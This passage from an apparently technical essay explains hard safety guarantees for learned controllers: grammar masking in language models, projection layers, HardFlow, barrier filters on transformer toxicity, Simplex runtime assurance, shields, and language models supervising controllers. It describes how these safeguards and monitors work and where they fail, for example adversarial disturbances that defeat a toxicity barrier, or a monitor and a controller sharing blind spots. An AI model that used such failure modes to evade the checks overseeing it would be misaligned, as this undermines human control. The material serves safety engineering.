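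Tokens complicate the second step because they don't line up with the symbols of a grammar. A vocabulary might contain "3", "3." and "3.5" as separate tokens, and perhaps one that joins the last digit of a number to the space after it. The decoder therefore has to run each token's characters through the automaton, and a token may span several symbols or end partway through one. Özgü and colleagues give the example of a small language with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After a model has written an opening bracket, "b" and "v", the parser is still in the state it reached after the bracket, because it tracks only completed symbols. The lexer, which tracks characters within a symbol, has already narrowed the options to those three operators. Checking a hundred thousand tokens this way at every step would be slow, so *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) analyses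 the vocabulary and the grammar's symbols together in advance.

A grammar can express a numeric range as rules about digits, as in the table. Ordinary code can also build a new grammar for each request. If the sensor reports low glucose, the code can build a grammar that allows only "Hold", so the model cannot order insulin.

A clamp and a mask on digits both keep the dose in range, but they can produce different doses, and the mask's result depends partly on how the vocabulary splits numbers into tokens. If the model would have written 12, a clamp with a maximum of 5 changes it to 5. A mask allows the "1", blocks the "2" and forces a decimal point, so the dose ends up between 1.0 and 1.9. If the vocabulary has "12" as a single token, the mask blocks that token immediately, and the model may produce an entirely different dose.

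Masking ensures only that the text so far can still become a valid command, so a length limit can cut the output off before it is valid. Suppose the grammar requires a condition after each dose, as in "Give 3.5 units if glucose is above 10", and the server stops the model at its token limit just before "if". A strict parser would reject the fragment, but a lenient one might read it as an unconditional order. The designer can prevent this by calculating the fewest tokens needed to finish from each state and masking any token that would leave too few. Refusing any output without an end marker also works, but sometimes leaves the system with no command.

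### Juice becomes insulin

Masking also changes which valid command the model is likely to give. Suppose a patient's glucose is low and the model begins its reply with "Give" 90% of the time and "Hold" 10% of the time. After "Give", it would nearly always continue, without masking, with something like "the patient some juice", which the grammar doesn't include, so only 1% of its continuations are valid, compared with 90% after "Hold".

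| Output | Model alone | With masking | Discard invalid outputs and retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give" and a dose | 0.9% | 90% | 9.1% |
| "Hold" | 9% | 10% | 90.9% |
| Invalid | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows the model's probability for each command, given that the command is valid. "Give" has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ and "Hold" has $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, so "Give" accounts for $0.009/0.099$, or about 9%. Masking gives 90% because both first words can lead to a valid command, and the mask ignores how likely each is to do so. Once the model has written "Give", the only valid way to finish the command is with a dose of insulin.

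The exact correction is simple to write down. Let $h(y)$ be the probability that the model, left to itself, would turn the text $y$ into a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that the right probability for the next token is

$$p(v \mid y)\,\frac{h(yv)}{h(y)}.$$

Masking replaces $h$ with 1 wherever $h$ is above zero. Calculating $h$ exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, which is not feasible for a large model.

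The effect also appears in real models. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked the model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. The constrained model ended its string with a 1 only 30% of the time, because whenever it started with a 0 it had to finish with four more 0s.

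### Restoring the model's preferences

Discarding invalid outputs and retrying gives exactly the right distribution. In the pump example it takes about ten attempts per command, but for a strict grammar and a long output it could take millions.

Park and colleagues propose ASAp, which starts as ordinary masking and updates its estimates of $h$ after each sample. The initial estimate is $h = 1$ for both "Give" and "Hold". If the first sample begins with "Give", ASAp records that the mask removed 99% of the probability after that word and lowers its estimate for "Give" to 0.01. On the next attempt, the chance of "Give" falls from 90% to 8.3%. Once a sample has also begun with "Hold", the chance of "Give" settles at the correct 9.1%.

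Real grammars have far more branches to explore. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, and for some problems the distribution barely improved. On one programming problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363. Overall, the two methods solved almost the same set of problems. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) traces ASAp's remaining distortion to its use of masking to draw each sample. The paper's method instead discards invalid samples and retries, recording dead ends to avoid repeating them, and this keeps the distribution exact.

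Both methods do this work while the user waits, whereas Özgü and colleagues move it to a one-off training stage. They collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the language model, record which are valid, and train a small model to estimate $h$ from the states of the parser and lexer and the candidate token. The decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate. Removed tokens keep a probability of zero, so the guarantee holds even if the estimate is bad. On 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, the simplest full version matched or beat plain masking on 12, and took an average of 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It was less successful on four database queries, and plain masking did best on one of them.

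*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) applies sequential Monte Carlo to language models. The method develops many partial outputs in parallel. If 100 copies of the pump model run with masking, about 90 write "Give" and 10 write "Hold". At the next token, the software multiplies each copy's weight by $L(y)$, the share of probability on tokens the mask allows. Each "Give" copy gets a weight of 0.01 and each "Hold" copy 0.9, so the totals are 0.9 and 9, and "Give" has 9.1% of the weight. The software then redraws 100 copies in proportion to their weights, which drops most of the "Give" copies and duplicates the "Hold" ones, and continues.

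The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. For example, a grammar for database queries can require that a column exists in some table, while a slower check confirms that it belongs to the table in the query. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) tested this combination with ten copies in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. On database queries, an 8-billion-parameter model was right 53% of the time alone, 56% with masking and 62% with the full method. When the task was to translate a described goal into a formal one, the figures were 6%, 9% and 42%. Much of the gain from 9% to 42% came from the slower check, which used a correct plan for reaching the goal that a system in use wouldn't have. Loula and colleagues found that correcting the distortion helped only modestly in these tasks, and they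 suggest that it may matter more for ordinary prose.

Developers can also retrain the model so that it is more likely to write what the grammar allows. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports an average gain of 9.8 points over greedy constrained decoding, across three tasks and three model sizes, with no extra computation when the model runs.

### Does the mask make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), an early and much-discussed paper, found that restricting models to JSON, a common data format, could hinder their reasoning but improved their accuracy at classification. Looser restrictions generally did less harm. Badly formed output was not the main cause of the differences.

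Results from 2026 separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the format. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) compares constrained and unconstrained generation with the same prompt and the same required format, and finds that constrained generation consistently does better. Reasoning inside JSON can still be worse than reasoning in free text. There is a short argument for why the mask itself shouldn't hurt. The decoder divides each allowed token's probability by $L(y)$, which is never more than 1, so a complete valid output $y$ of $n$ tokens has probability

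$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{L_1 L_2 \cdots L_n} \;\ge\; p(y).$$

Masking therefore never makes a valid answer less likely. If the examiner marks every invalid answer wrong, it cannot lower the expected score.

This makes one result from *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) puzzling. As one might expect, constraints raised one weak model from 0% to 75% and cut its token use from 37,705 to 4,440. But Hermes-4-405B, a much larger model, fell from 92.5% correct on its first attempt to 35.0%. The paper attributes such drops to strict grammar constraints. By the inequality, a mask alone could hardly cause this drop, so something else probably differed between the two conditions. The grammar may have blocked text that the other condition allowed, such as reasoning before the JSON.

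Small models have less capacity to spare for the format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes how a rigid schema can force a model with under 3 billion parameters to fit its reasoning into field names and quoted strings designed for software. But *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that constraints that fit the target code well help a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one. A practical compromise is to let the model reason in free text and apply the mask only to the final command.

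Accuracy is the wrong measure of safety here. The same inequality applies to valid wrong answers as to valid correct ones, so a mask can make a dangerous answer more likely. Without the mask, the pump model orders insulin for a patient with low glucose 0.9% of the time, and 90.1% of its replies are invalid, so the pump ignores them and can sound an alarm. With the mask, the model orders insulin 90% of the time. Its test accuracy could still go up, because the correct answer, "Hold", rises from 9% to 10%.

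Badly formed output can be a sign that something else has gone wrong, which is why MAKER discarded misformatted replies. A mask would have made those replies look normal. A designer who uses masking can keep the warning by having the system record $L(y)$ at each step and refuse to act when it gets very small. In the example, $L(y)$ falls to 0.01 after "Give".

Even a perfect correction for the distortion wouldn't make the command right. Like the clamp, the grammar guarantees the form and range of the dose but not that it suits the patient. A dose of 4.5 units for a patient who needs none is an example of what *The Constraint Tax* calls "wrong answer, valid schema".

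### Projection for continuous outputs

Many controllers output several numbers at once, and the limits connect them. Suppose a network controls two infusion pumps whose combined flow must not exceed 5 units an hour. Clamping each pump at 2.5 would work but would forbid safe combinations such as 4 and 1. A projection layer instead replaces the network's output $y$ with the nearest point in the allowed set $C$:

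$$P(y) = \arg\min_{z \in C} \lVert z - y \rVert.$$

For a single linear rule $a \cdot z \le b$, the answer is

$$P(y) = y - \frac{\max(0,\; a \cdot y - b)}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\, a.$$

If the network outputs flows of 4 and 3 but their total must not exceed 5, the layer subtracts 1 from each to give 3 and 2. With several rules, the layer has to solve a small optimisation problem each time the network runs.

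Projection has a useful property when $C$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the set. If the correct output $r$ is allowed, then

$$\lVert P(y) - r \rVert \le \lVert y - r \rVert,$$

so the correction never increases the error. In the example, if the right flows are 4 and 1, the error falls from 2 to about 1.4. Masked digits offer no such assurance. But the bound on the error is still only as good as the network, and 3 and 2 may be a fatal combination.

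HardNet and Pi-net build projection into the network itself, so the limits apply during training and not only in service. The network can then learn to make good use of the allowed set. One drawback of training through a projection is that when the raw output overshoots a limit, a slightly larger or smaller overshoot doesn't change the result, so training has no signal for reducing the overshoot.

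Obstacles usually make the allowed set non-convex. If a network places a robot at the centre of a round pillar, every point on the pillar's edge is equally near, so a tiny change in the output could send the robot round the other side.

### HardFlow

Robot planners increasingly use flow-matching models, which turn random noise into a finished path, image or other sample. The model learns a velocity $v_t(x)$, and the software starts from noise at $t=0$ and follows

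$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v_t(x)$$

until $t=1$, when $x$ is the sample. Nothing in this process prevents the path from going through a wall.

The usual remedy is projection, which can correct either the finished path alone or every intermediate version. Correcting only the finished path can push it far from anything the model would have produced. Correcting every intermediate version avoids this, but Li, Alim and Azizan (2025) argue in *HardFlow* that it is needlessly strict. The intermediate versions are mostly noise and the software discards them, so forcing each one around the obstacles can rule out good routes before the model has found them.

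HardFlow imposes the constraint only on the final sample. It treats small changes to the velocity as control inputs and looks for the changes that bring the path to an allowed endpoint, while keeping the changes small and, if the user wishes, the route short. Solving this for all the steps together would be too hard, because the constraint would have to pass backwards through the network many times. Li and colleagues break it into one problem per step, as in model-predictive control. With the simplest noise schedule, the expected endpoint from the current point is

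$$\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_t(x_t).$$

At each step, HardFlow adjusts this predicted endpoint to satisfy the constraint while keeping a cost function low, then calculates the intermediate point that would lead there. *Gradient-Free Generation for Hard-Constrained Systems* (2024) had used a similar cycle of extrapolating to the end, correcting and interpolating back. HardFlow adds the ability to optimize for other goals in the same calculation.

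HardFlow, the MIT team's method, appeared in a journal in September 2026. WebWire's press release *New method enables AI for safety-critical situations* reports "perfect constraint satisfaction" in experiments on robotic manipulation, maze navigation and image editing. Most competing methods either hit obstacles with the robot arm or took much longer routes. HardFlow needed about as much computing as most of them, or less.

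These results come from a finite set of runs, whereas the guarantee of a mask or a convex projection follows from how the layer works. When the allowed set is complicated, a numerical solver can miss an allowed endpoint. *MintFlow* (2026), a newer method that also looks for the smallest intervention, approximates the constraint with a straight line and may need repeated refinement when the constraint is strongly curved. A designer can restore the hard bound by checking every finished path and keeping the robot still if the check fails. The check covers only the constraint as written, so it won't protect a worker who is missing from the obstacle map.

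### Barriers inside text generation

Grammars cannot define toxic language, so some researchers have tried to apply the barrier idea from control engineering to a language model's internal state. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, model a transformer as a system that moves continuously, with depth in the network playing the role of time. A classifier gives the last token's representation a toxicity score $h_0$, and the system is safe while

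$$h = \gamma - h_0 \ge 0,$$

where $\gamma$ is the highest acceptable score. The controller can act only by nudging the representation of the first token, which then affects the last one through the network's attention.

An earlier filter by other researchers kept $h$ from going below zero but let it get arbitrarily close. Singh and colleagues want to keep it above a margin $\varepsilon$, and one of the functions they use for this is

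$$V(h) = \log\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $V$ is about 0.4 at $h = 0.3$, 2.4 at $h = 0.11$ and infinite at the margin, $h = 0.1$. Keeping $V$ finite therefore keeps $h$ above 0.1. At each moment, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies one linear rule, using the same projection formula as the two infusion pumps. They prove that $h$ never falls below its starting value or a chosen target level, whichever is lower.

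The proof depends on several conditions, which the paper states plainly:

- The classifier must be smooth. For one that isn't, the filter can use a smooth substitute with a known maximum error, which it subtracts from the margin.
- The text must start above the margin, and its score must not be worsening too fast. The method has no answer for a prompt that fails this test.
- Nudging the first token must be able to move the last one in any direction, and the classifier must respond to that movement. Engineers have to verify this for the particular model, and the guarantee ends if the state leaves the region where they verified it.
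- The nudges can be of any size and the filter updates them continuously.

The model also leaves out discrete layers, rounding and the sampling of tokens, all of which real language models have.

Singh and colleagues compared the new filter with the old one on a simulated transformer with two tokens and one attention head. In 150 undisturbed trials, neither filter let the score cross the toxicity threshold. The median closest approach was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the old one, but the new filter used about 56 times as much control effort. It also broke its own margin in 1.3% of trials, probably because the simulation updates the filter at intervals. With an adversarial disturbance of 0.1 on the control input, the score crossed the threshold in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the old one. Doubling the disturbance raised these rates to 65% and 78%.

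The barrier limits the classifier's score, so it does not correct a harmful sentence that the classifier rates as harmless. A mask at least acts on the tokens a deployed model emits. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models and leave even GPT-2, released in 2019, to future work.

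## Monitors, filters and backup controllers outside the network

A fixed grammar or clamp treats full acceleration the same way on an empty runway and ten metres from a wall. To tell these situations apart, a safeguard needs to measure the machine's state and predict how it will move. Control engineers therefore put a separate component between the network and the brakes, valves or motors. This component passes on a command if the machine can still recover after carrying it out, and otherwise changes or replaces it.

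If engineers can verify that component and it can always override the network, they may not need to verify the network. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach for every learned part of a critical system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that checking the safeguard gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that the check need not be repeated when the controller changes. A company could therefore retrain its network and keep the safeguard's existing proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The network proposes actions, and the runtime check controls whether they reach the machine.

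### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design, Simplex, in the 1990s. An untrusted controller normally runs the machine, a verified backup controller can bring it to safety, and a decision module switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The backup doesn't need to do the machine's job well, so a delivery robot's backup might only stop the robot.

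The hard part is switching in time. A car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states in which the machine can keep to the rules for ever. To stay in the smaller set, the decision module repeats a short check, perhaps ten times a second:

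1. It predicts the state that the network's command would produce by the next check.
2. It simulates the backup taking over from that state.
3. It confirms that the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere the machine can stay indefinitely, such as at a standstill.
4. It carries out the network's command if the path passes, and the backup's command if it doesn't.

Suppose the backup can save the machine from its present state. The network's command passes the check only if the backup could also save the machine from the next state. If the command fails, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still save the machine. The machine therefore always stays in states from which the backup can save it, whatever the network does.

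Engineers can also compute the whole safe region in advance, so the module only has to look up whether the next state lies inside it. This saves computing time in operation, but the calculation becomes intractable for machines with many state variables. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but its predictions get less accurate as the simulated recovery gets longer.

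*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup. Since the third step checks every recovery plan before it is used, the backup can itself be a neural network. If it fails to produce a safe plan, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. Engineers still have to verify the check and the equations it uses to predict the aircraft's motion.

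According to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the backup in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it has taken over, so one bad command puts the network out of use. Their design instead returns control to the network when it is safe to do so, and retrains the network during operation so that it triggers fewer switches. One of their test systems was an artificial pancreas. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also returns control, once the system is both safe and stable. Switching back too early can make control alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out the machinery.

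### Shields for discrete choices

When a network picks from a short list of actions, a program called a shield can remove the dangerous ones before the network chooses. Take a warehouse robot that uses one unit of battery charge per step, whether it moves or waits, and must never run flat away from its charger. The designer's program first marks as lost every state in which the robot is away from the charger with no charge. It then marks as lost every state in which all the actions lead to a lost state. A robot with one unit of charge that is two steps from the charger, for example, will be stranded whatever it does. The program repeats this until it finds no more states to mark. In the remaining states, the robot has at least as many units of charge as steps to the charger.

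The shield lets a robot three cells from the charger with five units of charge move one cell further away, which leaves it four cells away with four units. The shield then removes every action except moving back toward the charger. Constrained decoding similarly removes tokens that leave no valid way to finish. A shield also has to allow for events outside the network's control. If another robot could block the corridor, the program must treat a state as lost whenever some move by that robot would leave no way to reach the charger. The main limit is the number of states, because ten variables with 100 values each produce $10^{20}$ of them.

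Researchers often use shields while a network learns by trial and error. The usual alternative, subtracting points from the network's score for dangerous behaviour, discourages such behaviour but, as Hobbs and colleagues note, does not guarantee that the network will avoid it in operation. *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a September 2026 survey by Du and Chan, describes a "safety chip" for robots directed by a language model. The chip translates a user's rules into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and vetoes any action that would break them. A veto is enough only if some permitted action always remains, which the marking procedure establishes.

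### Braking in time

Brakes and steering take a continuous range of commands, so the safeguard can adjust a command instead of merely accepting or rejecting it. Engineers do this with a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive or zero in the safe region and negative outside it. For a car at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from a stationary obstacle, with maximum braking $a$, a suitable choice is

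$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The second term is the stopping distance, so $h$ is the distance to spare. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs 40 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². If the obstacle is 60 m away, $h$ is 20 m.

The distance $d$ would not work as a barrier function by itself. Pressing the brake changes the speed first and the distance only later, so at any instant $d$ is shrinking at the rate $v$ whatever the command is. The spare distance does respond immediately. If $u$ is the commanded acceleration, which is negative for braking, then

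$$\dot h = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{a}\right).$$

Coasting uses up 20 m of spare distance per second at this speed, and full braking uses up none. The safety condition is

$$\dot h \ge -k\,h$$

for some positive constant $k$. The spare distance may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. It follows that $h$ is always at least $h(0)\,e^{-kt}$, which never falls below zero if the car starts with $h(0) \ge 0$. Solving the condition for $u$ gives a limit on the command:

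$$u \le a\left(\frac{k\,h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The filter sends the car the permitted command that is closest to the network's own. Here that is the network's command or the limit, whichever is lower. With $k = 1$ per second and the car at 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | Distance to spare | Highest acceleration permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 10 m/s² (no practical limit) |
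| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (coasting) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 44 m | 4 m | −4 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

At 50 m, the filter passes a command of −3 unchanged but replaces a command of +2 with −2.5. A Simplex switch would let the car accelerate for longer and then brake as hard as possible. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods with a controller that always accelerated towards the wall. The filter intervened more gradually and was slightly more conservative. A larger $k$ makes the filter act later and more sharply.

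Full braking satisfies the condition whenever the spare distance $h$ is at least zero, so the filter has a command available. This is no longer true when $h$ is negative. From 39 m away, the car hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s even under full braking.

The limit does not depend on how the network chose its command. Even if the commands were random or came from an attacker, the car would still stop short of the obstacle as long as $d$, $v$ and $a$ are correct. For this hazard, an engineer can put a hard bound on a system with a random component, so the general claim that nobody can control a probabilistic component is false.

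However, the guarantee is sensitive to those three numbers. A delay of 0.1 seconds before the brakes act adds 2 m, which raises the stopping distance to 42 m. If the network accelerates the car at 3 m/s² during the delay, the stopping distance is 43.2 m. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop even without a delay. If it starts full braking 40 m from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

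Designers therefore assume the worst value of each quantity within stated limits. With braking of at least 4 m/s², errors of up to 1 m/s in speed and 1 m in distance, and the same delay at constant speed, the filter has to allow about 58 m. Hobbs and colleagues give a general version in which the condition must hold for every disturbance in a stated set. The proof does not cover ice if the designer's set includes only rain.

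The barrier also covers only the hazard it describes. If the network brakes hard on an open motorway, the filter passes the command unchanged, and the lorry behind may hit the car. A second barrier for the lorry might limit braking to 3 m/s² while the first requires 4, so no command would satisfy both. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (Mestres, Cortés and Sontag, 2025) shows how to build a smooth controller that satisfies any number of such conditions, but only in states where some command satisfies them all.

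Computing that command in real time takes a lot of processing power when there are many conditions. Mestres and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the controller, but the approximation may violate the conditions. Adding a projection layer such as HardNet restores the guarantee, though the controller may no longer be smooth.

### Fighter jets and learned pilots

The best-documented use of runtime assurance backs up human pilots rather than networks. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was telling him over the radio to recover when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force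 had started fitting the system in autumn 2014.

Auto GCAS is a Simplex design. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares it with a digital terrain map, and flies the manoeuvre if the path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain. On the F-16 it has a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. Pilots already train to do this, and Hobbs and colleagues say the familiarity helped pilots accept the system.

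Preventing collisions ranked third in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers used the results to set a rule that the system should wait until it has less than 1.5 seconds left to act. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off.

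Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more once they knew it was 98% reliable. If that means one rescue in 50 fails, it is excellent protection for pilots who rarely need rescuing. But a network that needed rescuing once every 1,000 hours would then crash about once every 50,000 hours, which is 20,000 times the usual limit for catastrophic failures in civil aviation. A completely untrusted network is acceptable only if its safeguard almost never fails. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

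ASTM International, a standards body, has turned the Simplex design into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269. The second edition, from 2021, allowed other kinds of filter. An aircraft may have several recovery functions, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones, and it may need two of them at once. One design deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would. The aircraft may then leave its permitted airspace to avoid the ground, so the airspace limit is not a hard bound even when every component works.

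Machine-learning software has flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in a programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In 2023, it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the safety pilots on board could have disconnected the software but never needed to during the dogfights. It also said the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Such rapid change is only practical when something other than the new software protects the aircraft. Here, much of the protection came from people, who can notice dangers that nobody wrote into a rule. The number of flights is also too small to show that failures are rare, since even 21 faultless flights would be compatible with a failure rate of about one flight in seven.

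### A language model as supervisor

Language models respond too slowly to control a brake directly. In most of the systems that Du and Chan survey, the model instead sets a target, a limit or an operating mode every few seconds or minutes, and an ordinary controller follows that setting at millisecond rates. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the last setting. Engineers can analyse late and missing answers with the methods they already use for late and missing messages in control networks, but confident wrong answers need separate treatment.

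Du and Chan treat it as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. A control loop is input-to-state stable if its state $x$ always satisfies

$$\lVert x(t)\rVert \le \beta(\lVert x(0)\rVert, t) + \gamma\big(\text{largest disturbance so far}\big),$$

where $\beta$ shrinks to zero over time and $\gamma$ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with its size. In other words, the loop gradually forgets where it started, and small disturbances cause only small deviations.

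The halving controller from the discussion of reachable sets is a simple example. Add an error $w_t$ of at most $W$ at each step, so that $s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + w_t$. The errors add up to at most $W + 0.5W + 0.25W + \dots = 2W$, and therefore

$$|s_t| \le 0.5^t\,|s_0| + 2W.$$

If every error is at most 0.1, the state settles within 0.2 of zero, however long the system runs. Without the halving, 1,000 errors of 0.1 could push the state 100 away from zero. Feedback in a stable loop keeps shrinking old errors, so it avoids the build-up that LeCun objects to, at least in the physical state.

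To apply this to a language model, we treat the setting it gives the controller as the ideal setting plus an error $\delta$. If the controller's command changes by at most $L$ times any change in the setting, the error changes the command by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$. The state then stays in a region whose size depends on the largest error and on the time between calls to the model. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem" because each system needs its own proof that the assumptions hold. They found almost no such proofs for systems with a language model in the loop.

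The stability result requires a limit on $\delta$ but does not supply one. Du and Chan write that no such limit is available in general, because a model can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Candidates for supplying one include uncertainty estimates, separate models that check the answer, and conformal prediction, which turns a model's outputs into sets that contain the right answer with a chosen average frequency. None of them yet gives the uniform limit that the template needs. A limit that holds on 99% of calls would fail about 14 times a day in a system that makes one call a minute.

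A designer can crudely limit the model's error by clamping its output. If the model may set an insulin pump's glucose target only between 5 and 8 millimoles per litre, its error is never more than 3. The designer then has to show that the pump is safe for every target in that range and for any sequence of changes between them. Switching between two stable modes can make a system unstable, and Du and Chan note that researchers have hardly analysed this for switches that a language model triggers. The region where the system is guaranteed to end up must also be small enough, because a guarantee of staying within 0.2 of zero is no use if the danger begins at 0.1.

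The guarantees get weaker as the model gets more direct control of the machine. When a language model writes controller code offline, engineers can verify the code with conventional methods before using it. RT-2, a robot model that issues actions directly, has essentially no formal guarantee. For groups of robots, Du and Chan find that only one design offers a real safety guarantee today, in which a separate filter enforces safety on what the language model proposes. In SwarmGPT, for example, a language model choreographs drones and an optimisation program corrects the waypoints.

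### Safe states, shared blind spots and overrides

All these methods need a safe state that the machine can reach. A car can usually stop safely, though not on a level crossing. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, but Hobbs and colleagues describe backup controllers that fly them in safe circles, and spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Switching off an insulin pump is safe only temporarily, because a patient who needs insulin comes to serious harm without it.

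The pump also has the equivalent of a stopping distance, because nobody can take back insulin that is already in the body. Suppose that each unit lowers glucose by 2 millimoles per litre and that glucose must stay above 4. A barrier for this is

$$h = G - 4 - 2I,$$

where $G$ is the current glucose and $I$ is the number of units still to take effect. With a reading of 8 and two units still to act, $h$ is zero and the filter must stop the pump. A rule that stops the pump only when the reading itself is low would act too late. But the effect of a unit differs between patients and from day to day, so the designer again has to assume the worst. Some harms have no barrier function at all, as when a language model gives bad advice, because no instrument measures the distance to them.

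A more serious objection is that the safeguard may depend on the same kind of network it is meant to guard against. If a neural network estimates the distance $d$ from a camera image and misses a pedestrian, the filter calculates that the road is clear and permits full acceleration. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a road without the pedestrian. If the driving network uses the same camera and perception software, it and the filter fail together.

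Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem, because mountains don't move and a stored map shows where they are. Cars can measure distance with radar or lidar, so the safeguard depends less on recognising what the obstacle is. The monitor can also reject implausible or outdated readings and slow the car when its sensors disagree. These measures make a shared mistake less likely, but someone still has to show how often the sensors miss an obstacle, which brings back the problem of testing for rare failures. The case for an external safeguard is therefore strongest when simple instruments can measure the danger, and much weaker when recognising the danger itself requires a neural network.

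Overrides also reduce performance. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, acknowledge that switching from an AI system to a traditional one at a safety threshold works in many applications, but object that it limits what the AI can do. In the braking example, allowing for a wet road and sensor errors increased the distance from 40 m to 58 m, and a car that leaves such gaps in heavy traffic will encourage other drivers to cut in.

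The loss can be small when engineers know the machine well. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports experiments on a detailed model of a microgrid, a small local electricity network. The backup took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, and the system stayed within its safety limits even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller's inputs. Retraining the neural controller during operation then prevented further violations by it.

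Retraining does not automatically reduce overrides. As with a projection layer, a network that trains behind a filter may get no signal to stop issuing the commands that the filter corrects. It may come to rely on the filter, and each extra override is another chance for the filter to fail. Penalizing each override encourages the network to stay away from the boundary, but too large a penalty makes it overly conservative. Hobbs and colleagues describe how best to combine the network and the filter in training as an open research question.

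## Can inputs steer a model to a chosen output?

A filter corrects a command after the network proposes it. Most people who use a language model instead try to get the right output from the start by choosing what to type. Whether this can work is what control theorists call a question of controllability, and researchers have tested language models for it.

### Reachable sets in a dialogue

A conversation can be treated as a system that moves in steps. The starting state $x_0$ is the text already in place when the user begins, and $x_t$ is the model's reply at turn $t$. The user's messages $u_0, u_1, \dots$ are the control inputs. A readout $h$ measures whatever matters about a reply, such as its length or the dose it orders, so $y_t = h(x_t)$. The reachable set from $x_0$ contains every measurement that some series of messages can produce:

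$$R_t(x_0) = \{\,y : \text{some } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \text{ give } y_t = y\,\}.$$

The controllable set contains the measurements that are reachable from every starting text.

Suppose a language model writes commands for an insulin pump, and we sort the commands into "hold", "low dose" and "high dose". With no starting text, the right message can produce any of the three. If the starting text describes a patient with low glucose, no message can produce "high dose". The controllable set, meaning the outputs that some message can produce, is then "hold" and "low dose".

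Both sets depend on which inputs are allowed. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that editing a model's internal activations almost always puts it in a state that no text prompt can exactly reproduce. Someone who can edit activations can therefore reach states that are unreachable by prompting alone.

### Steering a single token

The first large measurements concerned one token at a time. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, call a model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a set of examples if

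$$P\big[\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,\big] \le \epsilon,$$

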